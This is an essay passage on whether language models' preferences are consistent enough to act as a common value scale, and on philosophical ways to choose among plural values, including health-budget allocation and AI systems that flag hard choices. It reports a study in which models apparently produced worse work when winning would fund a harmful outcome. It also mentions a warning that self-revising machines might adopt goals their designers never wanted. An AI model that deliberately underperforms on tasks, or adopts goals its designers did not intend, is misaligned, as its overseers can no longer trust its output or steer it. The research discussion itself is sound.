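Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to seven models. They used four types of outcome: policies, and saving some number of animals of a given species, people of a given religion, or people of a given nationality. They made a separate fit for each model and type of outcome, 28 in all. The fits correctly predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the choices held back for testing, with an average of 94.4%.

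A ranking can correctly predict which option a model favours even when the model's choices fail strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and X over Z 60% of the time. The ranking X, Y, Z correctly predicts the favoured option in every pair, so its accuracy is 100%. But the choices fail the test, which requires the model to choose X over Z at least 90% of the time.

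The violations Chawla and colleagues found were also fairly small on average. With the instructions and order held fixed, the typical shortfall exceeded chance by 0.02 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Violations of that size often won't change which option the model favours. Easy choices also raise accuracy, since a model that always prefers to save more lives is predictable whenever the numbers are far apart.

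A model may rank outcomes in a fairly stable order even if how strongly it prefers one to another changes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this pattern when twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, and so could adding an investment that was clearly worse than another. These choices are unusually easy to put on one scale, since each investment is described by just two numbers.

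A currency must consistently measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving six models a description of what somebody wanted from a flight, a flat or a hotel room. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another. The person should then be indifferent between them when the second costs $80 more. If the model gives $30 when asked directly for that price difference, no single dollar scale fits both answers. The inconsistencies were large and persisted over repeated questions.

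Their test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally however much the person has already spent, which isn't quite true of people. The models were also predicting someone else's preferences. Still, if the exchange rate between two flights depends on how you ask for it, an exchange rate between lives is hard to trust.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

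Entries the models wrote for a preferred outcome beat those for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences, since entries written when winning would fund something harmful beat those with no stated consequence only 40.5% of the time.

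This result is evidence that the models' ranking of outcomes was not a currency for everything they did, since it didn't affect how well they wrote. It doesn't show that they had no ranking, because a conscientious translator may care which charity gets the prize money and still translate equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman caution that they didn't test the most advanced models.

### Plural values or unstable answers

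If a model's inconsistencies come from plural values, they should occur mostly in choices where those values conflict. For example, a model that favors both vulnerable people and people who obey the law might choose inconsistently between a jaywalking child and a law-abiding doctor, but it should consistently favor a law-abiding child over a jaywalking doctor. Its rankings should also stay the same when the wording changes in ways that don't affect the meaning. If swapping the labels "A" and "B" reverses a ranking, plural values are a poor explanation for the inconsistency.

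Researchers could also ask a model about many pairs in one conversation. If it has drawn a ranking that protects the vulnerable, it should save the child from one car and the pregnant woman from the next. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair separately, so they couldn't check whether a model's answers fit a single ranking. But answers within a conversation might be consistent only because the earlier ones influence the later ones. Researchers would therefore need to start many conversations with different pairs and check whether the same few rankings recur.

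Even when rankings are stable, differences between them might not come from different values. Two hedonists can rank the same holidays differently because they disagree about how pleasant each would be, and all of DeepSeek's rankings of cities were attempts to rank them by population.

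## How can one decide by several values without a common scale?

Someone with several values and no exchange rate between them still has to decide what to do. Philosophers who think most of us are in this position have described several ways to decide well. Critics tend to raise the same dilemma against all of them. If a method always gives an answer, it must rely on unstated weights. If it sometimes gives none, its users will have to choose arbitrarily in those cases.

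### Seeing what the situation calls for

Suppose a friend asks what you think of their novel, and you found it dull. You want to be both honest and kind, but you have never worked out how much honesty is worth how much kindness.

Aristotle thought that no rule could settle such cases in advance and that a wise person has to perceive what each one requires. He compared good judgement to the lead rulers that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. The philosophers David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum revived this view in the 1970s and 1980s. On their account, most of the skill lies in noticing what matters. Perhaps your friend is asking late at night after a bad week, and the book isn't due at the publisher for a month. A perceptive person might praise the dialogue tonight and mention the slow chapters on Saturday. Nussbaum treats rules as summaries of good decisions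 in earlier cases. They help when you are rushed or likely to be biased, but a new case may have features they leave out.

Even if a critic could find weights for honesty and kindness that fit a hundred of your decisions, the fit would be no evidence that you had calculated anything. The same is true of other as-if descriptions. Wiggins also stressed that there is no ready-made list of the relevant considerations. Somebody has to notice that your friend's bad week matters before the critic can add it to the formula.

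The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. When two perceptive people disagree, each can point to details the other missed, and that may end the disagreement. If it doesn't, an Aristotelian can say little more than that one of them sees better. We also have some reason to distrust confident judges. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts who judge case by case, and Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even formulas that weight every factor equally can do so. Researchers could check those predictions against an outcome, such as a student's later grades, but nobody can check in the same way whether you were right about the novel. So Meehl's results don't refute the Aristotelian view, but without such a check, people with poor judgement may never find out that their judgement is poor.

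### Making ends more specific

Wiggins thought that much deliberation is working out what would count as achieving an end. Henry Richardson turned this idea into a method in the 1990s. To specify an end, you add clauses about who, when, where, how or why until it no longer conflicts with your other ends.

The ends "be honest with friends" and "be kind to friends" conflict over the novel. You could specify the first as "tell friends about faults they can still correct" and the second as "don't hurt friends when it does them no good", so that they no longer conflict. You then tell your friend about the slow chapters if she is still revising, but keep quiet about them if the book has been printed. You haven't had to decide how much kindness an amount of honesty is worth, and you can use the more specific ends again when another friend shows you his paintings.

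But other specifications also fit together. "Answer any question a friend sincerely asks" is compatible with "break bad news gently". If those were your ends, you would tell her about the slow chapters even after the book was printed. A critic will say that anyone who picks the first pair has given more weight to kindness and hidden that weighting in the wording.

Richardson's answer is to compare how well each pair fits with everything else you care about. If you want your friends to believe your praise, for example, you have a reason to prefer the second pair, because friends soon discount compliments from someone who never criticises finished work. The critic may reply that "fits better" is itself a scale, but it at most ranks whole sets of ends, and it doesn't tell you how much honesty to exchange for kindness. Several sets may also fit equally well, or fit in ways that are hard to compare.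 Specification therefore reduces the number of arbitrary choices but may not remove them all.

### What we owe to different goods

Elizabeth Anderson thinks that we value goods in different ways as well as to different degrees. We respect strangers, love our children, admire paintings and use hammers. On her view, calling something good roughly means that it is rational to have a favourable attitude like these towards it. If goods call for different attitudes, she sees no reason to think of them as amounts of one thing.

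The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anderson's example in which you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks that in ordinary moral thinking we consider what we owe to each of them, rather than comparing the mother's total value with the friend's. You probably owe your mother help when her life is in danger, and you may owe your friend an explanation and an apology.

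This moves the difficulty to obligations, which can also conflict, and a critic will say that ranking them requires weights. Anderson can reply that we often rank claims by their type. For example, a bankruptcy court pays a lender whose loan was secured on a building before it pays an unsecured supplier, without comparing how much each would benefit from the money. This is a fair reply when there are settled reasons for the order, but it is less help to someone who must choose between donating a kidney to their mother and donating it to their sister.

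Anderson also holds that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it would have no practical purpose. She thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art, and that on a free Sunday afternoon it makes sense to leave room for whims. Chang answers that people sometimes need the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, as when a museum can afford only one of two paintings. Chang also thinks that few choices are like the free Sunday, and that goods can be comparable without having a value in common.

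Anderson's claim about truth seems too strong. A question can be pointless and still have an answer, such as whether the number of leaves on an oak tree is odd or even. But her account of attitudes doesn't depend on that claim, and it explains why someone who worked out what their mother was worth would seem to have misunderstood something.

### Ranking as far as the reasons go

Sen judges how well people's lives are going by their capabilities, the things they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, being able to read and taking part in public life. A fasting monk and a famine victim may eat equally little, but only the monk could eat more. Sen doesn't think we need one exact set of weights for capabilities.

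Suppose a province can build a clinic, a school or a stadium. Some people there think health matters most and others think education does, but the stadium comes last on every set of weights that anybody seriously proposes. The province can reject it without settling how much a year of schooling is worth in health. (Formally, this is a partial ranking based on a set of weights.)

Sen's method uses weights, and he wanted the public to discuss them openly. For that reason he declined to lay down a fixed list of capabilities for everyone. Public discussion may narrow the range of weights until the clinic or the school comes out ahead. If it doesn't, Sen would let the province build either. He compares someone who demands more than this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey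 had a good reason to eat from one, even with no reason to prefer it to the other.

Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities and says that governments owe every citizen a minimum level of each, so better schools don't make up for leaving people hungry. Someone has to set these minimums, which is a kind of weighting, and they don't determine which to meet first when a government can't afford them all. Nussbaum calls such situations tragic and thinks they should lead people to ask how to prevent them. One of her examples is poor families in India who needed their children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and free lunches, so that more of these children could go to school without their families losing as much income. Preventing a conflict is often better than resolving it, but prevention takes time, and the government must still decide how to spend this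 year's budget.

### Making a commitment

Chang's idea that we can create reasons by committing ourselves applies where Sen's method gives no further guidance. When options are on a par, what she calls "given" reasons, which come from facts about the options, can't settle the choice, but we can add a "will-based" reason by committing to one option. Once a musician has committed to an orchestra, an offer from a law firm that would earlier have been on a par with it is a worse choice.

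A commitment seems arbitrary if no reason guides it. Chang accepts that given reasons don't determine what to commit to, but she sees this as an opportunity, because people partly make themselves who they are through such choices. Committing to something can't justify just any choice, since will-based reasons matter only once the given reasons no longer guide us. For example, a gambler can't make it sensible to bet the rent by committing to it wholeheartedly.

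If commitments are so easy to create, it isn't clear why they should be hard to cancel. The musician could commit to law on Tuesday and to a slightly worse orchestra on Friday. Broome explains why choices should be consistent without appealing to new reasons. On his view, someone who chose law over a good career in music has already decided against a worse one, and should stick to that decision unless they are prepared to repudiate it. He accepts that people may change their minds, even if they end up worse off, but he finds it puzzling for someone to endorse both decisions at once.

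Broome's account is simpler than Chang's and covers most of the same cases, but it doesn't explain why some people feel that choosing a career or a spouse gave them new reasons. The main attraction of Chang's account is that it does explain this. On both accounts, nothing in the options determined the first choice. If that counts as arbitrary, some arbitrariness is unavoidable, although neither philosopher thinks it makes the choice irrational.

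### Dividing a health budget

Health services have to compare treatments as different as hip replacements and cancer drugs, and many use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to do it. To work out how much a year with a condition should count, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the answer is seven, each year with the condition counts as 0.7 QALYs.

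Suppose a hip replacement raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years, a gain of 3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and a cancer drug gives a patient four more years at 0.5, a gain of 2. If the operation costs £9,000 and the drug £40,000, the health service pays £3,000 per QALY for the first and £20,000 for the second. QALYs put pain, mobility, anxiety and length of life on one scale. Herlitz (2024) points out in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* that decision-makers can often work out exactly what to do from a norm such as maximising expected QALYs per dollar.

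QALYs leave out who benefits. Ten people who gain one QALY each count the same as one person who gains ten, and a gain for someone who is already very ill counts the same as a gain for someone with a mild complaint. Saving the life of a patient with a lasting disability may also produce fewer QALYs than saving someone who will recover fully, which many people find unjust. Choosing to count only QALYs is therefore a moral decision. *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* (2019) warns that paying too little attention to underlying values creates the false impression that priorities can be set by value-neutral methods.

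One remedy is to accept a higher cost per health gain when the illness is more severe. According to *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* (2025), Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom balance cost-effectiveness against severity in this way. If a country will pay £20,000 per QALY for most patients and £30,000 for the severely ill, it in effect multiplies the second group's QALYs by 1.5.

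Weighting benefits by severity puts need on the same scale as benefit, but somebody has to choose the multiplier, and the right number doesn't follow from the idea that severity matters. Boot describes a choice between giving one QALY each to 500 seriously ill patients and two each to 500 others. A multiplier of 1.5 gives the seriously ill a weighted total of 750, against 1,000 for the others, so the others take priority, while a multiplier of 2.5 raises the total for the seriously ill to 1,250 and reverses the result.

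Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, starts from the same two values, maximising health and allocating by need. He uses the small-improvement argument to conclude that sometimes, judged by these values, neither of two allocations is better and they aren't equally good either. He therefore proposes first discarding the ineligible options. For example, treating 400 of the seriously ill and wasting the rest of the budget is worse on both counts than treating all 500. He then proposes choosing among the remaining options using reasons based on collective commitments. A country's public promise to put the sickest patients first could be such a reason.

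In his 2024 paper, Herlitz gives this role to the process by which a health service decides. Norman Daniels and his colleagues developed a well-known standard for such a process, called accountability for reasonableness. *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness* (2019) explains that the standard's first condition is that decisions rest on reasons that all fair-minded people affected could accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources. The other conditions are that the reasons are public, that people can appeal decisions, and that someone enforces the first three conditions.

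Herlitz argues against calling the remaining options equally good and letting the process break the tie. If two options were exactly tied, curing one more patient's headache would make one of them better, and there would be nothing left to discuss. He also argues that reasons from a decision process are better suited to choosing among these options than another independent criterion. A third criterion would presumably be as controversial as the first two.

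Combining substantive criteria with procedures is meant to avoid the weaknesses of each. *The ethical canary*, by Charlton and DiStefano, says that reasonable people disagree about substantive criteria, while procedures may be indeterminate and may not be enough to ensure justice. Under Herlitz's two steps, a meeting can't choose to waste the budget, even if its procedure is perfectly fair.

But the worry about hidden weights returns once the health service has made several decisions. Suppose a panel treats the 500 seriously ill patients, which suggests that their QALYs count at least twice as much as the others'. The next year, it could give one QALY each to 500 patients as ill as the first group or 1.8 each to 500 less ill patients, and it chooses the less ill. That suggests a multiplier of at most 1.8, which is too low to fit the first decision. A panel that has to be consistent will gradually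 build up an exchange rate through its decisions, while one that doesn't will treat similar patients differently, and those who lose out will want an explanation.

The panel could say that it had changed its mind and explain its reasons, as Broome would allow. It could also accept the exchange rate and point out that the public had some say in it, unlike a number that an economist put in a spreadsheet. A rate that comes from decisions in this way is a policy, and the public can revise it. (Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, outlines another response, which is to stop measuring costs and benefits in one dimension.)

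### Machines that know when to ask

Computers can help with the first of Herlitz's steps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sharing livers nationally gets more of them to the sickest patients, but longer journeys are riskier for the organs. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, differences between regions, transport distances and how ill the recipients were. They identified the policies that did worse overall on these measures than some other policy, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

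Each of these policies still ranks patients automatically once it is in force. One scores patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. So people can choose a policy by several values and then apply its single scale thousands of times.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices themselves, meaning choices between options that are on a par. She thinks a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain or when options are incomparable, but not when they are on a par. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project to build such systems using simplified "toy" models. A recruitment program would flag a hard choice for the hiring committee, whose members would clarify what matters most to them. Their answer would decide the case and change how the program judged later candidates.

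The first practical difficulty is detecting hard choices. Wang explains that a program with one weighted total never finds any, while a program that relies on dominance can't tell them from easy choices. He suggests giving the program several sets of weights, like the appointing committee's, and having it report a hard choice when they favour different options. This would be slower and more expensive, and he hasn't tested it. Somebody would also have to choose the sets of weights, and the program would report too few hard choices if they were too similar and too many if they were too different.

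Wang says that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices. That is true of an agent that maximises one fixed total, but his own proposal combines several optimisers with a rule for comparing their answers. So the obstacle is the usual design, not machines in general.

Learning the weights from people's behaviour is difficult too, because a program can't infer from your ticket to Lisbon alone whether you preferred Lisbon to Barcelona or picked it without a preference. Researchers could ask people to label their own hard choices, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish them from ties or uncertainty.

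A machine also needs a way to resolve hard choices, since a self-driving car can't hand control to a passenger every time safety and speed conflict. It could choose at random, which Wang, unlike Chang, thinks is fine for minor choices, such as between Lisbon and Barcelona. Or designers could let it revise its own objectives, as people do when they deliberate. Wang says no known technology does this with anything like human autonomy. He also warns that such a machine might adopt goals its designers never wanted, and that some of these decisions may belong to people.

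*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected, instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. It also proposes a model of how people decide. We judge the options by each value separately, combine these judgements as far as we can, and then act on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options unranked against each other. They offer it as a description of people, not a design for machines, but a system that used it to interpret our choices wouldn't have to assume that we always have an exchange rate between our values.

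Wang objects that the standards for a role can conflict, as values do. An AI assistant that should be both honest and kind has the same problem with the dull novel as you do. But a role can reduce the problem, much as Richardson's specification does. A professional editor clearly should tell the author about the slow chapters, even if it is less clear what a friend should do.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent what people's values mean and why they hold them. In one example, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that the user means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They describe models of this kind as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.
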